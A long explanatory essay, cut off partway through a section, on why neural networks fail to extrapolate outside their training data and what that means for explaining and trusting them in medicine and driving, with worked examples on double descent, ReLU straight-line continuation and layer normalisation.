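# Why neural networks fail at extrapolation, and what this means for explaining and overseeing them in medicine and driving

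## The argument and the terms it uses

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of written instructions. To build one that recognises tumours, engineers collect thousands of scans that doctors have labelled, then run a fitting procedure that adjusts the program until its answers agree with the labels. Neural networks read medical images, drive taxis and write text, and in many of these jobs they do better than any handwritten program. But nobody wrote down the rules a network follows, so nobody can look them up for a patient or a court. The examples also don't determine how it will behave on a case unlike any of them.

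In *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (2020), Daniel Elton argued that a neural network works by filling in between its training examples. In his view, this explains both why the network fails on inputs unlike those examples and why no short set of rules describes it. His argument uses a few technical terms, one of which has two meanings.

### Training, testing and the edge of the data

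A neural network takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a scan, or a patient's age, weight and blood pressure. It processes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function (one whose graph is not a straight line) to the total, and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces the answer. The weights, also known as parameters, start out random. During training, an algorithm compares the network's answer on each example with the correct one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the errors are small.

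Engineers test a trained network on examples held back from training. The test assumes that the training examples and future cases are drawn independently from a single source, as the mathematician Mikhail Belkin states in *Fit without fear* (2021). The training distribution is the range of situations in that source and how often each occurs. A low test error indicates good answers only on new cases from that distribution.

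Suppose a hospital trains a network to estimate the risk of a heart attack, using data from patients aged 25 to 60. When the network estimates the risk for a new 43-year-old patient, it is interpolating, which means estimating an answer for an input that lies among the training examples. No training patient was exactly like this one, but many were slightly younger and many slightly older. When the network estimates the risk for an 80-year-old, it is extrapolating, which means estimating an answer for an input outside the region that the examples cover. The hospital's test score doesn't measure how well the network extrapolates, because the test patients were also aged 25 to 60.

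If the hospital lends the network to a clinic in a retirement town, there is a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations in training and those in use. A shift can happen without extrapolation. For example, a clinic whose patients are nearly all in their late fifties has a different mix of ages from the hospital's, but all of its patients are within the hospital's age range. The 80-year-old is an out-of-distribution input, meaning an input of a kind that the training distribution did not contain or almost never produced.

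With a single measurement, "among the examples" just means between the lowest and the highest. With several it needs a definition, and the usual one is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, writes it out. A point x belongs to the hull of the training points x₁, …, xₙ if

x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

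for some weights αᵢ that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Every weighted average of training points is in the hull, and nothing else is. This is stricter than checking each measurement by itself. If the young training patients all had low blood pressure and the older ones high, a 27-year-old with high blood pressure is within range on both counts and still outside the hull.

Ord also distinguishes hyperpolation, in which an input differs in some way that never varied in the training data. This happens, for example, when every training scan came from one machine and the hospital buys a different one. The ordinary definition counts hyperpolation as extrapolation because the new scan is outside the hull.

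Using the hull to define interpolation and extrapolation is a fairly recent convention in this field. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines both terms this way and reports that, surprisingly, a search of the machine-learning literature found no existing definition. The hull is also only a rough guide to difficulty. As *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes, a model may do better just outside the hull, near well-known cases, than inside it where examples are sparse. If the hospital had hardly any patients in their forties, the model might do worse on the 43-year-old than on a 61-year-old.

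### The argument in five steps

Elton was working on the computer analysis of medical images at the US National Institutes of Health. The reasoning runs as follows.

1. An over-parameterised network, meaning one with more adjustable numbers than it needs to fit its training examples exactly, fits them by local interpolation: its answer to a new input comes from the examples nearby.
2. Such a network therefore does not extract general rules from its data.
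3. It therefore fails on inputs outside the region that the data cover.
4. A few human-readable rules may reproduce many of its answers, but they misdescribe how it arrives at them.
5. Trust in such networks, in medicine and in driving, therefore needs supports other than explanations of that sort.

Step 3 is strongly worded. Elton writes that neural networks "have no hope of extrapolating outside their training distribution", and illustrates this with noisy points that lie along a parabola. A flexible network will fit a good curve through them by using the points on either side of each new point, but it never arrives at the relation y ∝ x². If the parabola turned into a sine wave halfway along, the network would fit that just as readily. On this view, the familiar story that a network learns to pick out a cat's whiskers is also suspect. The network is more likely to be interpolating over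 a very large number of features, some of them peculiar to the training set.

Step 4 depends on distinguishing two things people call explanation. One summarises which inputs lead to which outputs. The other, a mechanistic explanation, describes the computation the network carries out. Elton's example is a network his group trained to outline the L1 vertebra in CT scans. A radiologist finds L1 by going down the spine to the last vertebra with ribs attached and taking the next one. The network was brittle, and Elton guessed that it was doing something cruder, such as looking for a bright object just above the kidneys. The two procedures agree on ordinary patients, so someone relying on a summary of inputs and outputs could wrongly conclude that the network uses the radiologist's method.

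The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the general problem that many models can fit the same noisy data equally well while working quite differently inside. Elton cites a study of networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The study used heat maps to show which parts of a scan mattered. Such maps are a common type of post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a decision that a separate method produces after training. The maps changed from one training run to the next, although accuracy did not, and in some comparisons the runs differed only in their random starting weights.

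Step 4 also has separate support. Attempts to compress networks into simple models of equal accuracy usually fail on photographs and language, and even heavily compressed networks that do well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, need at least 100,000 free parameters. Elton takes this as a sign that a messy world leads to messy models. If that is right, short explanations could be misleading even for a network that extrapolates well, so a failure of step 3 would not refute step 4.

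The supports proposed for step 5 are a network that outputs reasons along with its decision, measures of uncertainty for both, and a "warning light" for inputs outside the network's range. The worked examples are medical, and driverless cars appear only as another high-stakes field.

### Double descent, the evidence for step 1

Elton bases step 1 largely on a discovery about the size of models. In the older view, a model with too few parameters cannot capture the pattern in the data, while one with too many also captures the noise and does badly on new cases. Test error plotted against the number of parameters should therefore form a U, and the modeller should aim for the bottom of it. A model with an "exact fit", meaning one that reproduces every training example with no error, should have high test error, far up the right-hand side of the U. A standard statistics textbook warned that such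 a model "will typically generalize poorly".

A classical theoretical guarantee supported the warning. As Belkin sets it out, the gap between true error and training error is, with high probability, at most on the order of √(c/n), where n is the number of examples and c measures the variety of patterns the model could have fitted. When c is small compared with n, training error is a reasonable estimate of future error. When a model is flexible enough to fit anything, training error is zero on any data and doesn't help predict future error.

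Practice had been moving away from this for years. Large networks with almost no training error were giving accurate answers on new data. Belkin describes an especially awkward case involving kernel machines, which are simpler relatives of neural networks that answer by weighing a new input's similarity to every training example. Experimenters scrambled a fraction q of the labels. In a two-class problem, no method can then get below an error of q/2 on equally scrambled test data, so at q = 0.8 the lowest possible error is 40 per cent, while random guessing gives 50 per cent. The machines fitted every scrambled label exactly, and one type still came very close to the lowest possible error with 80 per cent of the data corrupted. A guarantee that accounted for this would have to set an upper limit on error between 40 and 50 per cent, and no general guarantee is that precise.

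Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, found out what happens to the right of the U. They took 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and fitted a series of ever larger models of the form

h(x) = a₁φ(x; v₁) + a₂φ(x; v₂) + … + a_Nφ(x; v_N)

Here x is the image, each φ(x; v) is a fixed random feature of it, and the N coefficients a are the only numbers that training adjusts. This is a two-layer network whose first layer is frozen at random values. When several sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, the procedure picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.

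For small N, the test error fell and then rose, following the U-shaped curve described in textbooks. At N = 10,000, with one feature for each training image, the model fitted its training examples exactly but had "no predictive ability" on new digits. As N increased further, the error fell again and ended below the lowest point of the U. This pattern is called double descent. Belkin reprints the plot, which extends to 60,000 features and has an error scale marked from 2 to 88 per cent. Random guessing among ten digits would give an error of 90 per cent.

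Counting equations explains most of this. Ten thousand images impose ten thousand conditions on the coefficients. With exactly as many coefficients as conditions, there is generally only one exact solution, and the procedure has to accept it even if its coefficients are very large. With more coefficients there are infinitely many exact solutions, and the procedure can choose one with smaller coefficients, which roughly means a smoother function. Enlarging the model further can only widen the choice. Belkin and colleagues measured the size of the coefficients and found that it peaked where the fit first became exact, then shrank along with the test error as the model grew. Their preprint, *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), shows the effect in two ReLU networks that pass through the same ten points. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative input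 and the input itself otherwise, so in one dimension the network's curve consists of straight segments. The curve is jagged with 40 units and looks smooth with 4,000, and the scaled size of the coefficients falls from about 695 to about 159.

The team saw the same shape when training adjusted every layer of a small network. With 4,000 digit images and ten possible answers, the peak came near 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, or about 50 units in the middle layer. The shape also appeared in random forests, which average many decision trees and are not neural networks.

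It is unclear how far this supports step 1. Belkin and colleagues themselves pointed out that an exact fit to ImageNet, which has about a million examples and a thousand classes, might require a billion parameters. Many ImageNet networks of the time had fewer, and they noted that the old U-shaped curve was the better guide in that case. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) add that common precautions such as stopping training early remove the second descent, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and large image models improve with size.

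Language models are the clearest exception. According to *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024), their training text far exceeds what they can absorb, so they never come near an exact fit. Their training and test errors are almost identical. That could change as developers run short of new text and train on the same text repeatedly. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists as an open question whether language models can, under some conditions, fit their training text exactly without harm. The harm from an exact fit varies even in supervised learning. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign cases, where the model is right almost everywhere despite fitting noise, from tempered ones, where the model is roughly right but fitting noise clearly makes it less accurate.

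A larger gap is that every test image in the digit experiments came from the same collection as the training images. Double descent therefore describes performance on new cases from the same source, and it would look the same whether or not the model failed badly on data from elsewhere.

### Why filling in works so well

If networks only fill in between examples, their success needs explaining, and Elton drew on an explanation from neuroscience. In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue that people underrate interpolation because they imagine it with too little data. A scientist with a few measurements from a narrow experiment has to find the underlying law, because nothing else will carry over to the world outside the laboratory. Someone with millions of examples from all over that world hardly needs the law, because almost any new case will closely resemble some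 of those examples. Dense sampling therefore turns a problem of extrapolation into one of interpolation. In the hospital example, this means training on patients of every age, so that the network no longer has to extrapolate to the 80-year-old.

Hasson and colleagues' main example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million parameters. It was trained on 200 million images of 8 million people and scored between 95 and 99 per cent on common tests, including on people who were not in the training set. They attribute this to the coverage of the data more than to any understanding of faces. They say the same network would do poorly on East Asian faces if those were removed from the training set, and on profiles if it were trained only on faces seen from the front. They call the region covered by the training examples the interpolation zone, and illustrate its limits with a small network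 trained on part of a sine wave.

They set several conditions besides plenty of data. The world must have stable structure, the samples must be both dense and wide-ranging, the network needs enough internal dimensions to encode what it is given, training must aim at the right goal, and something must keep the network from fitting noise. An experiment by other researchers shows why structure matters. A network trained on images with randomly shuffled labels memorised nearly all of them but learned nothing that applied to new images. The same architecture, trained on the same images with the correct labels, also scored nearly 100 per cent in training, but it then labelled new images well.

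Hasson and colleagues acknowledge that a drastic departure from the familiar world would probably be catastrophic for such a network, and they "hope to rarely, if ever, encounter situations that would require such extrapolation". That may be good enough for recognising faces. It is harder for a hospital or a car company to rely on this hope, because the unusual case is often the one that injures somebody, and because sampling densely requires knowing in advance which features of the world will vary. For example, an engineer who never thought of age as a variable will not make a point of sampling older patients.

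Hasson and colleagues also disagree with Elton about what this means for explanation. They call artificial networks "glass boxes" because their builders know the architecture, the learning rule, the goal and every weight. They think the demand for human-readable rules misleads people. Elton accepts that one can explain a network by how it came about, much as evolution explains an animal, but wants a mechanistic explanation when deciding whether to rely on it.

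### Two meanings of "interpolation"

Belkin says a network interpolates when it fits its training data exactly. Ord uses the word to describe where a new input lies. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation by whether a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training data, and they warn readers not to confuse this with exact fit. An engineer can check for exact fit using only the network and its training examples, whereas checking whether a new patient lies inside the hull requires the patient's data and the training examples but not the network. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) similarly notes that a training set has a convex hull whether or not any model fits it.

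Neither fitting the data exactly nor predicting between data points implies the other. If five points lie on a straight line, the line through them fits exactly, and if it is the true law, it is also correct far beyond the last point. A rough trend line that misses every point can still predict values between them.

Elton shifts from one meaning of "interpolation" to the other. He starts with double descent, which concerns exact fit to the training data. He then describes networks that "interpolate each training data point" directly, without overshooting, and claims that interpolation "implies a corollary - the inability to extrapolate". By the end of the passage, he describes a network as fitting a flexible function to interpolate between nearby points. The corollary would follow if interpolation meant predicting from nearby points, but the experiments established only exact fit, which does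 not imply an inability to extrapolate.

Something has to fill the gap, namely a claim about what else the network does while it fits the points. Belkin's answer, that training favours smooth solutions, says a good deal about the space between examples and little about the space beyond them. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a case where exact fit and a general rule go together. Take a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰, and add to its training error a penalty

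γw₁² + γ²w₂² + γ³w₃² + …, with γ greater than 1

so that each higher power costs more to use than the one before. The model is flexible enough to fit pure noise. Show it points on a straight line, though, and it settles on the straight line, because that is the cheapest exact fit available. It is over-parameterised, it reproduces every example, and it has found the rule.

Wilson's polynomial has that preference because someone wrote it into the penalty. An ordinary neural network gets its preferences from its architecture and training procedure, and an exact fit to the training data does not alone show whether they favour the underlying rule or the neighbouring training points. One way to find out is to train a network on part of a curve whose formula is known and test its predictions on the rest.

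## Small networks asked to continue a curve

Hasson and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave, all with x between −5 and 5, which covers a little over one and a half cycles. The network had one input, one output and, between them, three hidden layers of 300 units each, for a total of about 180,600 weights. They then had it predict the wave's height at 10,000 new points with x between −15 and 15. Between −5 and 5, the predictions fell almost exactly on the true curve. Outside that range, the predictions were poor and followed no clear rule.

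A second experiment used a network with a memory, designed for sequences. The network received one second of a wave as 100 numbers and was trained to produce the next 100. The training waves had frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second, but none was exactly 3 or 4. The network could continue new waves at 3 and 4 cycles per second but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6. At 5 cycles per second, the input contained five complete cycles, so a program that had learned that waves repeat could have copied them.

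Both failures follow from Elton's argument that networks rely on nearby examples. The arithmetic of the units explains the failures more specifically and also identifies cases where a network should extrapolate correctly.

### The last straight piece

The mechanism is easiest to see in a ReLU network with one input, whose curve is made of straight pieces. The pieces meet at corners, where a unit switches on or off. No unit switches beyond the outermost corner, so the last piece continues in the same direction forever.

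Suppose the target is y = x² for x between −3 and 3, and the network has corners at the whole numbers. Write r(z) for the ReLU function, which is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The network is then

f(x) = −5x − 6 + 2r(x + 2) + 2r(x + 1) + 2r(x) + 2r(x − 1) + 2r(x − 2)

(Two more units can supply the term −5x.) The slope starts at −5, and each of the five units adds 2 to it as x passes that unit's corner. The network agrees with x² at every whole number from −3 to 3. In between, each straight piece lies slightly above the curve. The gap is widest, at 0.25, halfway along each piece. At x = 2.5, the network gives 6.5 and the true value is 6.25.

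Past x = 2, all five units are on and the network computes 5x − 6. This gives 14 at x = 4, where the true value is 16, and 44 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. The shortfall is (x − 2)(x − 3), so it grows roughly with the square of the distance past x = 2.

A finer fit inside the range barely improves the prediction outside it. With corners every 0.1 instead of every 1, the largest error inside the range drops from 0.25 to 0.0025, but the last piece has slope 5.9, and the prediction at x = 10 rises only from 44 to 50.3. Even with infinitely many corners, the last slope would be 6, the slope of the parabola at x = 3, and the prediction would be 51. An engineer who tested only between −3 and 3 would see the error fall a hundredfold and would not know that the prediction at x = 10 was still only about half the true value.

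In practice, training places corners less neatly. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same parabola with ReLU networks that could have at most twelve corners. When the number of training points rose from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. Most of this improvement came from better-placed corners, since the number in use rose only from 10 to 12.

They also tried smooth units, which changed the shape of the error, but none of these networks continued the parabola. A sigmoid unit levels off in both directions, and a network of 64 of them, trained on the parabola, bent towards plateaus near 20 and 23. A network of GELU units, which are common in language models, rose without limit on both sides. A single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side and nearly straight on the other, but fitting a U-shaped curve takes units that face both ways. At x = 200 the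 GELU network returned about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

### How soon the line begins

Every ReLU network must end in a straight line, because it has a finite number of corners. But some of those corners could lie well outside the data and happen to follow the curve for a while. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a result about how fast the network straightens. Pick any direction v from the origin, go a distance t along it, and then take a further step h. Their Theorem 1 states that

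[f(tv + hv) − f(tv)] / h → β as t → ∞

where β is a fixed slope that depends on the direction and on the training data. The theorem also gives a rate: the gap between the current slope and β shrinks at least in proportion to 1/t. Ten times further out, the limit on that gap is ten times smaller.

The proof covers a network with two layers of weights, trained with squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime. In this idealised setting, the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a particular scale, and learns in infinitely small steps. It then behaves like one of the kernel machines described earlier, with a measure of similarity that training doesn't change. Real networks have finite width and change their internal features as they learn, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

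Xu and colleagues also measured ordinary networks, in more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each combination, they chose 5,000 random directions, recorded the network's predictions along each one from the edge of the data outwards, and fitted a straight line to them. They measured the fit by R-squared, the share of the variation that the line accounts for, where 1 means perfectly straight. They write in the main text that every score was above 0.99, but the more careful figure, in their appendix, is more than 96 per cent of scores. A threshold of 0.99 is less demanding than it sounds, because a parabola over a comparable stretch would score about 0.95. Still, the networks failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, whatever the settings.

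### A network that fits exactly and extrapolates correctly

Continuing in a straight line is a mistake only if the true function bends. Xu and colleagues also studied when a network gets a linear target, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs, right everywhere. Their Lemma 1 states that 2d examples are enough for an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network with d inputs, if the examples are d points in mutually perpendicular directions and the d points opposite them. With two inputs, the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are enough. If the target is 3x₁ + 2x₂, their labels are 3, −3, 2 and −2. A network trained on those four examples computes 3x₁ + 2x₂ at every point of the plane, including (500, −40), where the answer is 1,420. The team calculated the infinitely wide network's predictions for 100 training sets of this kind, and the test error was zero to the precision of the computer.

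This is a counterexample to the corollary that Elton drew from double descent, and unlike Wilson's polynomial it needs no specially written penalty. The network has infinitely many weights and fits every training example exactly, yet its predictions are correct at any distance from them. A ReLU network does fail on the parabola Elton used as an illustration, but the reason is that its last piece is straight and can't follow the parabola's curve.

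Real training data rarely comes in such neat sets, so Theorem 2 replaces the 2d points with a looser condition. The training examples must come from a region that surrounds the origin, meaning that a connected part of it meets every ray from the origin. A cube around the origin satisfies this. Under this condition, the network's predictions converge to the linear target as the number of examples grows, again in the neural tangent kernel regime.

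The training data must cover every direction because a ReLU network can bend. If all the training values of x are positive, the network can fit them with the right slope and still bend at zero, and the data don't determine its slope for negative x. Ordinary linear regression doesn't have this problem because its slope is the same everywhere. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant in the training data, or allowed some inputs to take only positive values, extrapolation errors were much larger than when the data covered every direction.

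Suppose risk in the hospital example did rise in a straight line with age and blood pressure, each measured from the average patient. The hospital whose young patients all had low blood pressure and whose older patients all had high blood pressure would have no examples in two of the directions it needs. Xu and colleagues suggest that misleading correlations do harm in the same way. If every camel in a photo collection stands in a desert, the collection has no examples in the direction "camel, but no sand". This is their interpretation of the theorem, and they do not prove it for photographs.

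Networks with different kinds of units extrapolate different functions well. In their experiments, two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratic functions well. Four-layer networks of the same units did not, because squaring a square produces higher powers. Rocha and colleagues make a similar point with |x|, which has a single corner at zero. A ReLU network trained on an interval around zero continues it with essentially no error. They add that the training data must cover every corner, so a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth will not produce the rest, even though it could represent all fifty.

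### Networks that drift to a constant

The networks in these experiments had at most a few dozen inputs. A photograph has thousands, and large networks often behave differently from small ones on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied image and text networks on eight datasets, with test inputs such as noisy photographs and sketches of objects the network had seen only in photographs. To score how unusual each test set was, they trained a simple model to tell its examples from the training examples. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions came to a single constant.

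The constant was close to the best answer one could give without seeing the input. For a network trained with squared error to estimate a quantity, that answer is the average of the training answers, and for a classifier it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the way signals pass through the layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds constants called biases. Unfamiliar images line up less well with the weights than familiar ones, so they produce weaker signals, which shrink from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the biases. The team measured this shrinkage in networks that classified digits and small photographs. They also calculated the output with the signal in a late layer set to zero, and it was close to the predicted constant.

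Kang and colleagues proved, for much simpler ReLU networks with two classes, that the signal collapses unless it lies close to one narrow direction in each layer. They hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs usually miss this direction, and the measurements support this. They also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to mislead the network, and they cannot fully explain when the drift occurs.

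The findings of straight-line growth and drift to a constant are compatible because the experiments move away from the data in different ways. Xu and colleagues made the inputs ever larger along a fixed direction. Turning a photograph into a sketch, by contrast, changes its pattern but keeps the pixel values within the fixed range for images. Rocha and colleagues point out that the type of output also matters, since a classifier's probabilities cannot exceed 1 but a network that estimates a quantity may have no upper limit. They restrict their claim about runaway predictions to networks without such limits.

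### Bounded answers

Engineers can also cap the output with layer normalisation, which many modern networks already use. It subtracts the average of a layer's values from each value, then divides by their spread. If a much larger input makes all the values ten times as large, the division cancels the factor of ten.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that if a fully connected network has one layer normalisation step anywhere in it, then for any finite training set there is a limit that the expected output never exceeds, however distant the input. Without such a step, there is at least one training set on which the expected output grows without limit. Both theorems assume infinite width and training to convergence, and "expected" means averaged over random starting weights. The guarantee depends on training as well as architecture,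 because some weights fit the data as well as possible but give unbounded outputs even with layer normalisation. Gradient descent in this regime does not reach those weights.

They tested the theory on small networks of ordinary width, trained on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the training range, the predictions of networks without layer normalisation continued in straight lines, while those of networks with it soon levelled off. Layer normalisation also helped on some real data. They trained networks to predict a structural measurement of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. R-squared was about 0.50 with layer normalisation and 0.31 without. On new proteins within the training size range, the scores were nearly equal, at about 0.60 and 0.58.

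A bounded answer can still be wrong, and it can be further from the truth than an unbounded one. At x = 10, the ReLU network in the worked example gives 44 and misses the parabola by 56. A network that levelled off at 9, the height of the curve at the edge of the data, would miss by 91. On the straight-line data, the correct answer was to continue the line, as the networks without normalisation did, rather than level off. Ziomek and colleagues say that stable extrapolation need not be correct. They argue for it on safety grounds, because a network that sets the voltages in a robot arm should not produce an enormous one when a camera image is unusually bright.

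A moderate error may be worse for a doctor than an extreme one. Suppose the average risk of a heart attack among the hospital patients in the training data is 4 per cent, and the 80-year-old's true risk is 20 per cent. A network that drifts to the average reports 4 per cent. A doctor would question a risk of 400 per cent, but 4 per cent looks like an ordinary result. Rocha and colleagues also consider a plausible constant prediction more dangerous in some respects than one that visibly runs away.

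Designers can influence what the constant will be. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network whose predictions drift to the averages will decline. These networks declined more often as the images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers drifted as well, but declining was never the right answer in their training data, and they almost never did it.

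### What the data leave open

All these networks continue a curve in some way that their design favours. Better training might seem able to fix this by finding the right continuation in the data. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, set out why it often can't. Their main example compares sin(x) with the polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

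Between −π and π, the polynomial differs from the sine by less than 0.01. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Their Proposition 1 makes this precise for noisy data. Suppose that two candidate laws differ by a typical amount ε within the training range, and that someone has n measurements there, each with noise of size σ. For any method of choosing between the laws, there is at least one of the two that it correctly identifies with probability no higher than

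Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.01, σ = 1 and 100 measurements the limit is 52 per cent, hardly better than tossing a coin. With a million measurements the limit is so close to 100 per cent that it no longer rules anything out. The proposition therefore applies only when noise hides the difference. It does not cover the team's own sine experiment, which had no noise, and they say so.

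The choice can go wrong even with little noise. In 300 trials, Aguilar and colleagues had a program choose inputs for data from a sine wave. The options were sine-based inputs, two sets of polynomial inputs and the plain number x. The program chose the sine-based inputs 81 per cent of the time when it compared the options on held-back points from within the training range, and every time when it compared them on a strip just beyond that range. An engineer can do the same by setting aside the cases at the edge of the data for testing, instead of a random sample. In the hospital example, this would mean training on patients up to 55 and testing on those from 55 to 60. The test would reveal some failures of extrapolation before the model was used on the 80-year-old, but only failures that begin near the edge of the data.

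### Supplying the missing knowledge

When the training data don't determine how a curve continues, one option is to build the curve's law into the inputs. Aguilar and colleagues trained two identical networks on a sine wave between −π and π, giving one plain values of x and the other sin x and cos x. Both had an error of 0.3 per cent inside the training range. On the next full cycle, the error was 155.9 per cent with plain x and 0.3 per cent with sin x and cos x. The sine and cosine inputs place every x on a circle, so a point from a later cycle lands where the training points already are, and the network only has to interpolate.

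This nearly gives the network the answer, but the team found related effects with less revealing inputs. They trained models on 1,881 planets that orbit close to their stars and predicted the orbital periods of 481 more distant ones. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the orbit's size and the star's mass. A neural network's error on the distant planets was 79.0 per cent when it was given the plain measurements and still 60.9 per cent when it was given their logarithms. Linear regression on the same logarithms had an error of only 3.8 per cent, because it continues the straight line beyond the training data.

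In an artificial periodic task with four interacting inputs, converting only some of the inputs to the correct periodic form led to larger errors outside the training range than converting none. The case for encoding a law is weaker for images. The team trained a network to find tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals and tested it on slides from another hospital, which used a different staining procedure. A correction based on the physics of the dyes raised the network's score (the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) from 0.754 to 0.984, but simply standardising the colour channels of each image raised it to 0.987. The improvement came from removing the difference between hospitals, which did not require knowing the physics of the dyes.

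Another option is to build part of the procedure into the network. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with shortest routes. The standard Bellman–Ford method repeats one step:

d(u) ← the minimum, over neighbours v, of d(v) + w(v, u)

Here d(u) is the length of the shortest route found so far to junction u, and w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u. Only the addition is linear, not the minimum. A graph neural network applies the same small network to each pair of neighbours and combines the results, usually by adding them. The small network then has to approximate the minimum by itself, which it does badly outside its training range. If engineers build the minimum into the combining step, the small network only has to learn the addition. Trained on maps of 20 to 40 junctions, this version did well on maps of 50 to 70 junctions with longer roads than any in training. Xu and colleagues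 proved that the approach works for one simpler task, finding the largest number of connections at any point of a graph. For other tasks it remains a hypothesis supported by experiments.

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, looked for a more general kind of structure. They argue that a model needs building blocks that behave differently, for example by growing or oscillating, and they classify the blocks by the differential equations they satisfy. Their first proposition is that, without enough variety, some curves will pass close to all the data but no version of the model will come near those curves. They prove this only for blocks that all satisfy the same linear differential equation, a condition ordinary neural networks don't meet. They do prove that the outputs of networks of tanh or sigmoid units flatten exponentially fast to a constant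 in each direction.

As a first step, they combined sigmoid networks of different depths into one. This reduced the mean squared error in continuing a sine wave from 1.172 to 0.082, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on a tanh curve. On electricity data, the improvement nearly disappeared in the longest forecasts. Their theorem suggests this would happen, since a sum of sigmoid networks also flattens eventually.

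### Smoothness and exactness

Mathematicians have long continued functions beyond the data by assuming the functions are very smooth. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) uses holomorphic functions. Such a function equals a power series near every point, and its values on any small region determine it everywhere else. Sine and x² are holomorphic, but |x| is not because it has a corner.

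Suppose that every training input lies between −1 and 1 and that the test inputs may lie anywhere between −ω and ω. Adcock and colleagues prove that, for functions that are smooth enough, the error at the worst point of the larger region shrinks steadily as the number of examples m grows. In one typical case it shrinks almost as fast as 1/m, apart from a contribution from noise. The main condition in that case is

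[(ω + √(ω² − 1))³ − 1] · B < ε

where B measures how rough the function is, added up over its inputs, and ε is a fixed allowance. The bracket is about 2.8 when ω = 1.1 and about 51 when ω = 2. Doubling the range therefore demands a function about eighteen times as smooth as extending it by a tenth does.

The theorem holds for polynomials and for a family of tanh networks constructed to imitate them, and it assumes that training finds the best fit in the family. It doesn't guarantee the same result for networks trained in the usual way. In one experiment, an ordinary fully connected network learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. Its error outside the training range kept falling as the sample grew, though more slowly than its error inside. The x² example shows that the choice of model still matters even when the target is smooth, because a ReLU network's predictions diverge from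 the curve outside the training range.

Rocha and colleagues make the most sweeping claim, that a system generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that produced the data. A close approximation fitted to one region doesn't qualify. They support this with examples rather than a proof. Their best evidence is the contrast between |x| and x², where the same kind of network succeeds on one and fails on the other, as their criterion predicts. But Adcock and colleagues prove that some approximations can become as accurate as one likes well outside the data without ever being exact. Rocha and colleagues could reply that their criterion concerns exactness, not accuracy. That would make the criterion harder to refute but less informative, since a system that is exact everywhere must be computing the right function.

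They also offer a rule that is easier to use: an output inherits the limits of every fitted component between it and the input. They tested this on a quantity that falls with the square of the distance from a centre. Some of their networks received only the distance, calculated exactly, so the angle could not affect the answer. At new angles, these networks had an error of 0.046, about the same as in training. At new distances, where the answer depended on the fitted part, their error was 4.88, worse than the 2.42 of ordinary networks. An engineer could have predicted this difference between the two tests from the design alone.

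Rocha and colleagues also had a program search through formulas instead of adjusting weights. It recovered sin(x² + y²) from points in a small region, which also let it identify which distant questions could be answered from its data. When they removed sine from its allowed operations, the program returned a wrong formula. Here too, extrapolation depended on something people had supplied, in this case the sine.

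In all these experiments the researchers chose the training range, so they knew which test points lay outside it. It is much harder to tell whether a photograph or a patient's record with thousands of measurements lies outside the range of the training data.

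## Image and patient datasets: how often a new input lies outside the data

The convex hull is easy to draw when each patient has only two measurements, such as age and blood pressure. If each training patient is a nail in a board, positioned by those two values, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the nails. With a few hundred training patients, most new patients fall inside it.

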